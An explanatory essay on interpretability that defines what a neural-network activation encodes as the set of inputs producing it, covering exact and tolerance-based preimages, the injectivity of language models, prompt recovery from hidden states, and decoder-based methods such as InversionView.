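# Defining what a neural representation encodes by the inputs it cannot tell apart

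## What it means to define content by indistinguishable inputs

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output through a long series of simple numerical steps. The list of numbers it computes at one place in the network for one input is called an activation. Training adjusts the weights that produce these numbers, but nobody assigns the numbers meanings, so researchers who want to know how the network works have to find out afterwards what information they carry. This work is called interpretability.

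One way to define what an activation encodes is to consider all the inputs that produce it. The activation encodes whatever those inputs have in common, but not what varies among them. This works because when two sentences produce exactly the same activation, nothing computed from that activation alone can depend on which sentence was the input.

### Preimages and partitions

An activation site is one place in the network, such as the output of a particular layer at the last word of a sentence. In a trained network with no randomness, each input x produces exactly one activation at a given site. This part of the network is therefore a function f, and f(x) is the activation that x produces. The preimage of an activation z is the set of all inputs x with f(x) = z. Mathematicians write it f⁻¹(z), though f need not have an inverse. A preimage can contain many inputs, one, or none.

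Two inputs count as equivalent if they produce the same activation. This is an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense because it has three properties. Every input is equivalent to itself. If x is equivalent to y, then y is equivalent to x. And if x is equivalent to y and y to w, then x is equivalent to w. The third property guarantees that the classes of equivalent inputs never overlap. If one input belonged to two classes, everything in the first would be equivalent to everything in the second, and they would be one class. Closeness lacks the third property, because a chain of small steps can end far from where it began.

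A partition divides a set into non-overlapping classes that together cover it. Every function partitions its inputs into one class for each value it takes, so the class for an activation is its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) describes this geometrically, as a network gluing together the inputs it maps to the same point. Gluing can change the shape of a space, as when joining the two ends of a strip of paper makes a ring.

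The partition stays the same under any re-encoding that keeps distinct activations distinct, such as multiplying them all by ten, rotating the coordinates, or replacing each one with its own code word. As a result, the partition contains no information about distance. Two activations that differ only in the ninth decimal place count as different, just like two at opposite ends of the space.

### The definition

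An activation encodes what is true of every input in its preimage and of no input outside it.

*InversionView* (Huang, Panwar and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with an activation that encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John. Changing "John is on leave today" to "John has a cute dog" leaves the activation the same, but changing John to Mary alters it. From this activation alone, one could conclude that the subject was John, but not what the sentence said about him.

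What an activation encodes must be true of every sentence in the preimage and false of every sentence outside it. "The subject is a person" is true of every sentence in the preimage, but it is also true of sentences about Mary, which lie outside, so it follows from what the activation encodes but is not all of it. "The subject is John, and he is on leave" is true of nothing outside the preimage, but it doesn't meet the definition either, because it is false of the sentence about the dog, which is in the preimage.

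Strictly, the content is the set of inputs, and "the subject is John" is someone's description of that set. The description can be wrong, and there may not be a good one. For example, a class can mathematically contain all the sentences about John and forty unrelated sentences about the weather. The activation then encodes "John, or one of these forty", and no simpler description is accurate.

A claim about what one activation encodes differs from a claim about what a site encodes. One activation's preimage may contain only sentences whose subject is John, while the preimage of another activation at the same site mixes sentences whose subject is Mary with ones whose subject is Susan. Only the first activation encodes the subject's name. The site encodes it exactly when no class of indistinguishable inputs mixes two names. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025) states the classical result behind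 this, that a quantity that depends on the input can be recovered from the class alone exactly when it is constant on every class.

In a rival usage, an activation represents the input that caused it. *Readout Representation* (2025) calls this the causal view and contrasts it with an informational view, on which an activation represents whatever information its numbers carry. On the causal view, the activation above represents "John is on leave today" because that sentence was the input. Identifying the cause seems to me the wrong thing to want from an account of content.

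The network received the sentence, but no later step could recover the part about leave from the resulting numbers. The preimage definition follows the informational view.

### Five values, and what survives relabelling

A simple example without a network is a function on the values 1 to 5 that sends 1, 2 and 3 to the output 1, and 4 and 5 to the output 5. It partitions the inputs into two classes, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. An output of 1 encodes that the input was at most 3, and an output of 5 that it was more than 3.

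John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, used this function in an argument about which structures inside a network are worth interpreting. He began by noting that one can reversibly re-encode the numbers in any layer and undo the encoding at the start of the next layer without changing the network's behaviour. An interpretation that changed under such a re-encoding would depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. So he asked what would remain if one allowed every reversible relabelling of both inputs and outputs.

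In the discrete case, relabelling the inputs and outputs preserves only the sizes of the classes. The function above has classes of sizes 3 and 2. A function that sends 1, 2, 3 and 4 to one output and 5 to another also has two classes, but their sizes are 4 and 1, so no renaming of the five values turns one function into the other. Relabelling preserves nothing else, because it can turn any function into any other with the same list of class sizes and equally large sets of inputs and possible outputs. To construct such a relabelling, we match each class of the first function with a class of the same size in the second, pair off their members in any order, and pair off the outputs accordingly.

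For continuous inputs, size is uninformative, because a smooth reversible map can stretch a short interval into an infinite line. Near any one point, such maps preserve only the number of independent directions in which the output can change. They also preserve the overall topology, such as whether the inputs that map to zero form a line, a circle, or two circles.

Wentworth doubted that this would be enough. He guessed that low-dimensional summaries would make a bit less than half of interpretability possible, and that the remaining topological structure would add only a little. His main worry was sparsity, which means that each part of a computation depends on only a few others. Sparsity ought to matter to any working theory of networks, but if any coordinates are allowed, some choice of them will always make a layer sparse, so finding sparsity there is uninformative. He concluded that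 something has to restrict which relabellings are allowed, and suggested the data, the random distribution from which the initial weights are drawn, or the training process.

The preimage definition takes the first of these options, allowing the activations to be relabeled but keeping the inputs fixed. There are 52 ways to partition five values, but if the inputs could be relabeled too, there would be only 7 kinds of partition. For example, the partition into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} would be equivalent to the partition into {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4}. With the inputs fixed, the first partition encodes whether the input is at most 3, and the second encodes whether it is odd.

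Wentworth was wary of relying on the data in this way because it brings in the investigator's knowledge of structure, when the aim was to find the network's. That concern seems right. In the example, the function puts 1, 3 and 5 in the same class, but the label "odd" comes from a reader who knows arithmetic. The function itself might be a lookup table.

### A linear unit

Most of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results. A unit with two inputs, x and y, and weights (3, 4) outputs 3x + 4y. The inputs (1, 1) and (5, −2) are very different, but the unit outputs 7 for both, since 3 + 4 = 7 and 15 − 8 = 7.

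A unit that computes 3x + 4y outputs 7 for both (1, 1) and (5, −2). These inputs differ by (4, −3), and the unit's response to that difference is 12 − 12 = 0, so moving any distance in that direction from any input leaves the output unchanged. The preimage of 7 is the whole line through (1, 1) and (5, −2), the preimage of 8 is a parallel line, and the partition consists of all such lines. An output of 7 encodes that 3x + 4y = 7. It encodes neither x nor y individually, but it rules out combinations of them, which is easy to miss if one considers x and y only separately.

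Most networks apply a nonlinear step after the weighted sum. A common one, the rectifier or ReLU, replaces negative results with zero. With a rectifier, the preimage of 7 is still the line 3x + 4y = 7, but the preimage of 0 becomes half the plane, every point where 3x + 4y is zero or less. An output of zero therefore tells us less about the input than a positive output does.

Add a second rectified unit with weights (4, −3), and the activation becomes a pair of numbers. The earlier collision disappears, since (1, 1) now gives (7, 1) and (5, −2) gives (7, 26). The preimages at this one site come in several shapes:

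| Activation | Preimage | Example inputs |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 1) | a single point | (1, 1) |
| (7, 0) | a half-line | (−3, 4) and (−7, 7) |
| (0, 0) | a quarter of the plane | (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) |
| (−1, 0) | empty | none |

The same two units can determine the input completely or narrow it down very little, depending on where the input falls, so any statement of how much a layer encodes is at best an average over inputs.

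*Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks* (Carlsson, 2019) gives the general rule for a rectified layer. Each positive output confines the input to a hyperplane (the counterpart of a line in higher dimensions), each zero confines it to a half-space, and the preimage is the set of inputs that satisfy all these constraints. *The Preimage of Rectifier Network Activities* (Carlsson, Azizpour and colleagues, 2017) had already given a procedure for computing complete preimages from the weights. For fully connected layers, though, Carlsson notes that the computation needed to find the intersection grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. So although the definition is exact, working out the full preimage is impractical for a network of realistic size.

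### Finer and coarser partitions

One partition is finer than another, and the other coarser, if each of its classes lies inside a single class of the other. For example, sorting sentences by the subject's name is finer than sorting them by the name's first letter, because sentences about John and sentences about Jane all go under J. The coarsest partition puts every input in one class, so the activation encodes nothing. If the function is injective, each input has its own class, which is the finest partition, and the activation encodes the input in full.

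In many pairs of partitions, neither is finer than the other. For example, sorting the values 1 to 5 by whether they are odd gives {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4}, while sorting them by whether they are at most 3 gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Someone who had both outputs could intersect these classes to get {1, 3}, {2}, {4} and {5}, which is finer than either partition. The second linear unit refined the first unit's partition in the same way.

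Suppose that a later stage of the network, g, receives only the activation f(x). If f(x) = f(x′), then g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), so inputs that share a class at the first stage share one at every later stage. A later stage can merge classes but cannot split them. For example, checking only whether the linear unit's output is positive merges infinitely many lines into two half-planes. But if the unit's output is 7, no later computation on that number can recover whether the input was (1, 1) or (5, −2).

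If a network gives different outputs for two inputs, those inputs must have produced different activations at every stage that all the information has to pass through.

The condition that g receives nothing else often fails in practice. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its result to a running total that already contains the results of earlier layers. A distinction missing from one layer's result can still reach the network's output through this total. So if a component's output is the same for two inputs, that component does not carry the difference between them, but the network may still carry it elsewhere.

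### Content in bits

The class of inputs that an activation cannot tell apart defines what it encodes. If each input has a probability, the amount of information encoded, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the class's total probability. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Rarer classes carry more bits because the inputs they rule out have a higher total probability.

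When the five values are equally likely, the class {1, 2, 3} has probability 3/5 and carries about 0.74 bits, while {4, 5} has probability 2/5 and carries about 1.32 bits. The average, weighted by probability, is 0.97 bits. For the function with classes of sizes 4 and 1, the classes carry about 0.32 and 2.32 bits, but the average is only 0.72 bits because the output that singles out one value occurs just a fifth of the time.

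The formula follows *Information, learning and falsification* (Balduzzi, 2011), which defines the "effective information" of an output as log₂ of the number of possible inputs minus log₂ of the number in the output's preimage. The two quantities are equal when all inputs are equally likely. The formula's average over outputs is mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Falsifiable ⇒ Learnable* (Balduzzi, 2014) adds that the information is zero exactly when every input gives the same output, which is the coarse extreme above. Merging classes can only raise their probability, so a later stage that receives only the activation can never increase the number of bits.

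These numbers depend on the probabilities of the inputs as well as on the network. Balduzzi chose equal probabilities, arguing that any other choice adds information from outside the system, but real inputs are far from equally likely. If the input were 4 or 5 only once in a hundred times, the class {4, 5} would carry 6.6 bits instead of 1.32, even though the function would be the same. For continuous inputs, an exact preimage usually has probability zero, as the line 3x + 4y = 7 does under any smooth distribution, so the formula gives infinity. Getting a finite answer requires rounding the activations or allowing some tolerance.

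Bits also leave out what the content is about. "At most 3" and "odd" both come to 0.74.

### Where the definition came from

Researchers were studying networks through their preimages before the current interest in language models. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) asked "What is encoded by a CNN?" (a convolutional network, the usual design for image recognition at the time). They took the 1,000 numbers that such a network computes for a photograph just before its final step, and searched for other images that would give nearly the same numbers. Their opening figure shows five visibly different results that are practically equivalent to the network. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015) said they aimed to study the "equivalence class of images" that share a representation.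 They restricted the search to natural-looking images, because training leaves a network's behaviour on other images more or less unspecified.

In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2019) asked the same question about single neurons. Their answer was the set of natural-looking images that excite a neuron to a level within a chosen range. For a neuron that responds to volcanoes, the images they generated at both high and low levels showed volcanoes, but those at high levels had much more lava and smoke. They could not have seen this difference by finding only the single most exciting image.

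Balduzzi wrote in 2011 that a deterministic system categorizes its inputs by preimage. Wentworth arrived at the same sets, which he called level sets, from his question about coordinates. Huang and colleagues then defined what an activation in a language model encodes as its preimage. They observed that different inputs rarely produce exactly the same activation in realistic networks, so they counted an input as a match if its activation came within a chosen distance ε of the original, and called the resulting set the ε-preimage.

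## Choosing the inputs, the site and the tolerance

The exact definition has a problem when applied to language models. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in the usual kind of language model, different prompts almost never produce the same activation. If each activation comes from a single prompt, it encodes everything about that prompt, so no activation encodes only that the subject is John.

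The theorem concerns decoder-only transformers, the design behind GPT and Llama. These models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and read them from left to right. Every layer computes one vector for each token. The vector at the final token, called the last-token state, is the only one that depends on the whole prompt, and the model uses it to predict the next token.

### Why two prompts almost never collide

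Nikolaou and colleagues fix two prompts and look for the weights that would make them collide, rather than fixing the weights and looking for prompts that collide.

The linear unit from the previous section shows why this helps. It computed 3x + 4y and gave 7 for both (1, 1) and (5, −2). With general weights a and b, the two outputs are a + b and 5a − 2b, which are equal only if 4a = 3b. This equation defines a line in the plane of possible weights, and the example used (3, 4) from that line so that the two inputs would collide. The line has measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have probability zero of landing on it.

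A transformer is not linear, but its steps are real-analytic, meaning that a power series gives the function's exact value near every point. Polynomials and exponentials have this property, and so do their sums, products and compositions. For two prompts s and s′, let h(θ) be the squared distance between their last-token states when the weights are θ. Then h is also real-analytic, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. Therefore, if one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, almost every setting does.

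Such a setting is easy to construct. If the prompts end in different tokens or differ in length, one can switch off everything except the embeddings (the input vectors for each token and position) and choose different embeddings for the two endings. If the prompts differ only before the last token, one can set an attention head, a component that moves information between positions, so that the last position draws almost entirely on a position where they differ.

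Random initial weights therefore separate any two given prompts with probability one. There are finitely many pairs of prompts up to a fixed length, and a finite union of measure-zero sets has measure zero, so with probability one the initial weights separate all of these prompts at once.

Training could still move the weights onto a collision. Gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. A step could flatten a whole region of weights onto a thinner set that lies inside the collisions. The determinant of the step's derivative measures how much the step shrinks or expands volumes near a point. This determinant is also a real-analytic function of the weights and is nonzero for at least one setting, so it vanishes only on a set of measure zero. Everywhere else the step is locally invertible and cannot flatten a region. The weights therefore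 still have probability zero of being on a collision after one step, and by the same argument after any finite number of steps, provided the step sizes are between 0 and 1. The same result holds for training on small batches of data.

One can still build a collision by hand by giving two tokens identical embeddings, so that swapping one for the other never changes any state. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from the last-token state to the model's output, so that even the next-token probabilities would identify the prompt.

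### Looking for collisions and recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, and compared about 5 billion pairs of last-token states. They counted any distance below 10⁻⁶ as a collision and found none at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.620 apart after the last. Most of the closest pairs were fragments of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. They then extended the ten closest prompts with every possible next token and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

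In another test, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and ended each one with "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". All the prompts lead to the prediction "dog", so the Wikipedia passage is irrelevant to the next word. Even so, the closest two final states in Mistral-7B were 3.494 apart.

If the states identify the prompt, it should be possible to recover the prompt from the states. Their algorithm, SipIt, does this using the states at all positions in one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that state. If the match is "John", it then tries "John" followed by each candidate for the second token and compares the results with the second state. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of size V takes at most T × V trials, whereas trying whole prompts could take V to the power T.

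SipIt uses gradients to try promising candidate tokens first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the states of GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds per prompt on average. Trying candidates in random order also worked but took over an hour. The method can still identify the right token from a noisy state if the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

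Recovering the prompt from the last-token state alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left open how to do it efficiently. Even with the states at all positions, as in the GPT-2 experiments of *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), injectivity guarantees only that the correct answer is unique, and the difficulty is in computing it.

When read exactly, then, a last-token state encodes the whole prompt, including any blank lines at the end. This holds at the first layer and at the last. The theorem also covers random initial weights, so an untrained network encodes just as much as a trained one. Nikolaou and colleagues see this as a foundation for interpretability, because if a probe fails to find something, the information cannot be missing from the state. But a definition that gives the same answer for every layer of every model cannot help us learn what a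 particular layer does.

### Where the theorem stops

The proof needs smooth activation functions, which excludes rectifiers because they are flat on one side of zero and rise on the other. With rectifiers, whole regions of weights can make two inputs collide, since both can land on the flat side. This matters little for current language models, because all 18 that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed, including versions of Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, used smooth functions.

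The assumption of real-number arithmetic is more serious. A last-token state in Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, so there are at most 2^65,536 possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each token contributes about 17 bits, and beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible states. The model accepts prompts more than thirty times as long. Some of its long prompts must therefore produce exactly the same state, although nobody is likely to find such a pair by sampling. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) proves a general bound of this kind. A transformer of precision p can distinguish at most (1 + 2r/p)^(dm) inputs of m tokens if its input embeddings have d dimensions and length at most r.

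von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the argument about training leaves out common practices such as clipping gradients and updating weights at low precision. Strictly speaking, no model trained on a computer meets the theorem's conditions. That makes the experiments more important than they would otherwise be.

Von Strauss tested Llama-3 and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 texts, mostly film reviews and web pages. At full precision (here 16-bit), no two prompts gave identical last-token states. Von Strauss then rounded the stored states to evenly spaced levels. Rounding to 8 bits, or 256 levels per number, still produced no collisions. Rounding to 4 bits, or 16 levels, produced 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions at 4 bits, but they had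 rounded the weights instead of the states, and a model with coarse weights can still compute finely graded activations.

The same study varied the length of the prompts from 16 to 512 tokens. The distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour stayed roughly stable relative to the typical length of the vectors. But the distance between two states divided by the number of tokens in which their prompts differ, measured at the worst 1 percent of pairs, shrank as the prompts got longer. Von Strauss concludes that editing a token moves the state less in a long prompt. This may well be true, but the measurement is weak evidence for it because the pairs were random. Two unrelated texts of 512 tokens differ almost everywhere, so the ratio would fall with prompt length even if the states stayed equally far apart.

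### Why image networks differ

The theorem depends on the set of prompts being finite. Pixel brightness varies continuously, and a continuous map from a space with more dimensions to one with fewer cannot be injective. For example, random weights almost surely make the linear unit separate any two points chosen in advance, but whatever its weights, the unit gives the same output along entire lines.

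A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the network that Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted reduces a photograph to 1,000. An image can therefore typically vary in more than 149,000 independent directions without changing those 1,000 numbers. Early layers can contain at least as many numbers as the image, so this argument does not apply to them.

Each number in a stored image usually has only 256 possible values, so images are not continuous, but counting bits leads to the same conclusion. The photograph takes about 1.2 million bits and the activation, at 32 bits per number, takes 32,000, so an enormous number of images must share activations. Most of these images would look like noise. Nikolaou and colleagues leave vision transformers as an open problem.

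### Allowing a tolerance

For language models, the usual repair is to use the ε-preimage instead. Huang and colleagues define it, for an activation z, as

B(z) = {x ∈ X : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here X is the set of inputs under consideration, f gives the activation at the chosen site, D measures the distance between activations, and ε is the tolerance. To within ε, an activation encodes whatever is common to the inputs in X whose activations lie within ε of it and absent from the other inputs in X. Setting ε to zero gives the exact preimage. The researcher has to choose X, the site, D and ε, and each choice can change the answer.

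The effect of ε is easiest to see in a small transformer that Huang and colleagues trained to add three-digit numbers. They took the output of one attention head at the equals sign for the sum 550 + 737, and trained a second network to generate other sums with similar activations. The generated sums entered the ε-preimage in this order:

| ε | Sums that enter | What all the sums so far share |
|---|---|---|
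| below 0.009 | 539 + 709, 560 + 794 | the first number begins with 5 and the second with 7 |
| from 0.009 | 710 + 571, 774 + 507 | one number begins with 5 and the other with 7 |
| from 0.073 | 570 + 691, 660 + 512 | one begins with 5 and the other with 6 or 7 |
| from 0.102 | 805 + 507, 516 + 865 | one begins with 5 and the other with 6, 7 or 8 |

As the tolerance grows, the order of the two numbers is lost first, which makes sense because order doesn't affect a sum. Next, the 7 can no longer be told apart from nearby numbers, though the 5 still can. Huang and colleagues used ε = 0.1 for this task, just below the step at 0.102, so a slightly larger tolerance would have included inputs with an 8 in place of the 7.

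They argue that conclusions drawn with different values of ε differ in detail but do not conflict. This follows from the formula, because every input within 0.05 of an activation is also within 0.1 of it. Increasing ε can therefore only add inputs, and anything true of every input in the larger set is also true of every input in the smaller one.

Looking only at the nearest few inputs, with no fixed tolerance, can be misleading. At the plus sign in the same model, the closest matches for 982 were numbers such as 986 and 985, which suggests that the activation encodes the first two digits. But Huang and colleagues compared all possible activations at this site and found that no two were more than 0.0184 apart, so any larger ε includes every input. The model's predictions barely changed when they replaced the activation with its average, so the model did not use the digits even though they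 were detectable there.

### Why the sets overlap

Suppose that three inputs, a, b and c, produce the one-number activations 0, 0.08 and 0.16, and that ε = 0.1. Then a is close to b, and b is close to c, but a and c are 0.16 apart. The ε-preimages are:

- {a, b} for the activation of a
- {a, b, c} for the activation of b
- {b, c} for the activation of c

These sets overlap, so they do not form a partition. The activation of b appears to encode nothing, since every input's activation is close to it, even though the site separates a from c. The measure of content in bits also loses its meaning as an average. If the three inputs are equally likely, the sets have probabilities of 2/3, 1 and 2/3, which add up to more than 1.

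Merging everything connected by a chain of close pairs would restore a partition, but with enough inputs such chains can link activations that are very far apart. Rounding, which von Strauss's 4-bit test used, also restores a partition, but its boundaries are arbitrary. For example, 0.06 and 0.14 both round to 0.1 at the nearest tenth, while 0 and 0.08 round to different numbers, although each pair is 0.08 apart.

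With exact preimages, inputs that share a class at one stage share one at every later stage that receives only that activation. Using a tolerance removes this guarantee too, and this loss matters more in practice. If the next layer multiplies its input by ten, a and b end up 0.8 apart, far outside the tolerance that made them equivalent.

### Choosing the distance

The typical length of activation vectors grows with depth, so a fixed tolerance on Euclidean distance becomes stricter in later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, a tolerance of 0.01 would merge some prompts after the first layer and none of those tested after the last. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the Euclidean distance by the length of the activation they are studying. For GPT-2 Small they switched to cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

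They made the switch because normalized Euclidean distance gave very few matches at ε = 0.1, and sometimes none. They had to raise ε to 0.4 to get the interpretation that cosine distance gave at 0.1, which they attribute to GPT-2's activations having 768 numbers instead of 32 or 64. But a cosine distance of 0.1 is nearly the same tolerance as a normalized Euclidean distance of 0.4. For vectors of equal length, the square of the normalized Euclidean distance is twice the cosine distance, so a cosine distance of 0.1 corresponds to a normalized Euclidean distance of √0.2, or about 0.45. The same ε of 0.1 was therefore over four times as permissive for GPT-2 as for the smaller models.

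Cosine distance also ignores length, so it treats (7, 1) and (14, 2) as the same activation. This is fairly harmless for the running total in a transformer, because most models rescale that total before each layer uses it. It is riskier for a single attention head, because the head's output is added to the total, and doubling that output doubles the head's contribution.

Both measures treat all directions alike, which Huang and colleagues list as a limitation. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, uses a formula that accounts for how much each direction affects the prediction. When a state changes by a small vector δ, the next-token probabilities change by approximately ½ δᵀFδ, measured as a KL divergence (which is zero when two distributions are identical). The matrix F describes how sensitive the prediction is to each direction. If the sensitivity is 100 in one direction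 and 0.01 in another, the formula gives a change of 0.5 for a step of length 0.1 in the first direction and 0.00005 for the same step in the second.

One could base a distance on δᵀFδ, so that two activations count as close if the model makes nearly the same prediction from both. However, the formula is only reliable for small changes. When Bell removed the 128 most sensitive directions from a middle-layer state in Mistral-7B, the prediction changed by only 0.06 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The distance would also miss anything the state contributes to later tokens but not to the next one.

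Unlike the exact partition, an ε-preimage based on Euclidean or cosine distance also depends on the coordinates, because stretching one coordinate axis can change which inputs are close.

### Choosing the inputs and the site

What an activation appears to encode also depends on the inputs one compares. Huang and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences that mention two names and then repeat one of them. In one example, Mary and John go to a store and the sentence breaks off at "John gave a drink to", so the next word should be "Mary". Attention head 5.9 seemed to contain almost no information, although earlier work had found that it influences the answer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the head may detect the sentence pattern itself. Their method cannot reveal features that all the inputs share. Every input in their set had this pattern, so a head that only detected it would give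 nearly the same output for all of them.

The remedy is to include inputs that lack the suspected property. Allowing every possible string of tokens creates another problem, because most strings are gibberish. An ε-preimage full of them may have no useful description, much like the images of noise that share an activation with a photograph. It makes sense to start with the kind of text the model will receive, then add pairs that differ only in the property of interest, since random samples rarely contain such pairs.

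The choice of site involves a trade-off. The last-token state contains nearly everything about the prompt, so its ε-preimage at a small tolerance is a list of near-copies of the prompt. The output of a single attention head is usually much more selective and easier to describe, but it supports a claim only about that head, not the whole network.

With text, the site also includes a position. Huang and colleagues usually accept a match at any position in the other input. For one head that copies a name in the drink sentences, they found similar activations at "gave" as well as at "to". The head was doing the same thing at both words, since a name can follow either. They would have missed this if they had compared only activations at "to".

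### How much the tolerance decides

One objection is that the researcher decides what the activation encodes by choosing ε. A last-token state encodes the entire prompt when ε is close to zero and nothing when ε is large enough. At some value in between, it will encode something that sounds reasonable, and Huang and colleagues say they varied ε until they could read coherent concepts from the results. A researcher who expects to find a concept could stop at the value that produces it.

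They defend the tolerance by arguing that later parts of the network can use large differences more easily than small ones, so it removes the information least likely to be used. In the addition model, the differences at the plus sign were tiny and removing them had no effect, which supports this argument. Von Strauss also proves that a set of activations stays free of collisions under any error smaller than half the distance between its closest two members, and that larger errors can make those two collide, so if later computation is at all noisy, small differences disappear first.

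But networks can also amplify small differences, as one of Huang and colleagues' examples shows. They trained a small transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string. Partway through the first layer, some strings with eight occurrences were only about 0.065 away from a string with seven, inside the tolerance of 0.1. After the next step of the same layer, the closest ones they show were 0.158 away. Someone who examined only the earlier site would have concluded that the activation did not distinguish seven from eight, although the next step did. Under Bell's formula, too, a short step in a sensitive direction can matter more than a long one elsewhere.

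So the defence is a reasonable guess about most differences, but it can fail for any particular one. The objection is also only partly right, because the researcher chooses ε but the network determines the order in which distinctions disappear as ε grows. In the addition example, no choice of ε would have blurred the 5 before the 7. Reporting results for a range of tolerances, as in the table above, therefore gives the reader more information than reporting a single one, and makes it harder to pick the value that suits a hypothesis.

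## Finding the matching inputs and reading what they share

Once a researcher has chosen the inputs, the site, the distance and the tolerance, the ε-preimage of an activation is a definite set. The researcher then has to find its members and see what they have in common. The difficulty depends mostly on the number of possible inputs. Two numbers from 100 to 999 make only 810,000 addition problems, and a computer can run a small network on all of them. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens makes about 10^102 prompts of 20 tokens, which is too many to list. Random guessing won't work either, because almost none of these prompts would produce an activation near the given one.

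Huang and colleagues get around this by training a second network to propose likely matches. Their procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. If the input set is small, run the network on all of it and keep every input whose activation is within ε. If it is large, train a second network, called a decoder, to generate inputs from activations, and sample from it many times.
2. Run each sample through the original network and compute how far its activation is from the one under study.
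3. Compare the samples inside the tolerance with those outside it, and form a hypothesis about what only the inside ones share.
4. Write new inputs that could refute the hypothesis, and compute their distances too.

Under this definition, two kinds of sentence would refute the hypothesis that an activation encodes only that the subject is John. One is a sentence about Mary that falls inside the tolerance, because the activation then cannot encode the name. The other is a sentence about John that falls outside it, because something besides the name must have made the difference.

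Activations at one site can differ in how much they encode, so Huang and colleagues looked at dozens of inputs per site before describing what the site does.

### The decoder

The decoder is a small language model, with two layers in most of the experiments. It generates an input token by token, and at every step it has access to the activation and a label for the site the activation came from. The label allows one decoder to be used for every site in the network.

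Training the decoder requires no human labels. Huang and colleagues ran the original network on ordinary inputs, stored the activations, and trained the decoder to reproduce each input from one of the activations that input produced. They used 100 million examples for the addition network.

Training a decoder to recover the original input from an activation also lets us find other inputs that could have produced it. Suppose an activation encodes only that the subject is John. The rest of the sentence can't be recovered from it, so the decoder performs best in training when it assigns probability to all the sentences that could have produced the activation, according to how common they are. Sampling from the decoder repeatedly then gives many different sentences about John.

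A sufficiently powerful decoder could return the original input every time, because activations in language models almost always differ at least slightly between inputs. To prevent this, Huang and colleagues add random noise to the activation before decoding it, or raise the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. They adjust both until the samples cover the whole range of distances from zero to ε.

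### Checking the samples

The decoder is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands, so Huang and colleagues check its output. They run every sample through the original network, measure the distance, and reject any sample that falls outside the tolerance, however plausible it looks. At ordinary settings, 88.6 percent of samples fell within the tolerance for the addition network, 67.7 percent for a network that counts letters, and 58.0 percent for GPT-2 Small. A lower rate makes the work take longer but does not make the accepted samples any less genuine.

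Knowing whether the decoder has left something out is much harder. Suppose an activation encodes the name John, but the decoder generates only past-tense sentences about John. Every sample would pass the distance check, and a reader would wrongly conclude that the activation also encodes the tense. Missing groups of inputs always bias a reading towards too much content.

Training discourages such gaps because the decoder's loss is large on any training input to which it gave a low probability. Huang and colleagues also tested for gaps in the addition task, where they could list every input. For eight randomly chosen activations, they computed the decoder's probability of generating each of the 810,000 sums and plotted it against the sum's distance. Every sum inside the tolerance had a reasonable chance of appearing. The probability fell with distance, and sums near the edge were sometimes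 rare at ordinary settings, but noise and a higher temperature made the probabilities more even.

This is good evidence for the addition task, but a complete check is possible only when the input set is small enough that the decoder isn't needed. For larger sets, Huang and colleagues rely on counterexamples. All the ones they wrote fell outside the tolerance, as their hypotheses predicted, but counterexamples can only test for gaps that someone has thought of.

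### Counting letters

The simplest network in the paper counts letters. It reads a string such as "vvzccvczvvvzvcvc|v:" and predicts how many times the letter after the bar occurs before the bar, in this case 8. It has two layers with one attention head each, and it was right on 99.53 percent of the test strings.

In each layer of a transformer, an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention step and processes each position separately. In the first layer, the letter after the bar attends to its earlier occurrences. Huang and colleagues read the activation at that letter before and after the MLP, for a string containing three g's. Before the MLP, every matching string had g after the bar, but the number of g's varied, and two strings with four g's were closer to the original activation than one with three. After the MLP, only strings with three g's were within the tolerance. The MLP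 had made the count more precise, as it did for the strings with seven and eight occurrences described earlier.

In the second layer, the colon attends to the letter and copies information from it. The matches at the colon still had a count of three, but in many of them the queried letter was c or m instead of g. The network no longer needs the identity of the counted letter, and most of that information is gone at this site, but some remains. For a string with five m's, a small enough tolerance at the same site admitted only strings whose queried letter was m or t.

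Attention weights alone would not have revealed this. They show that the colon reads from the letter's position, but not whether it reads the letter's identity or its count, which are both available there.

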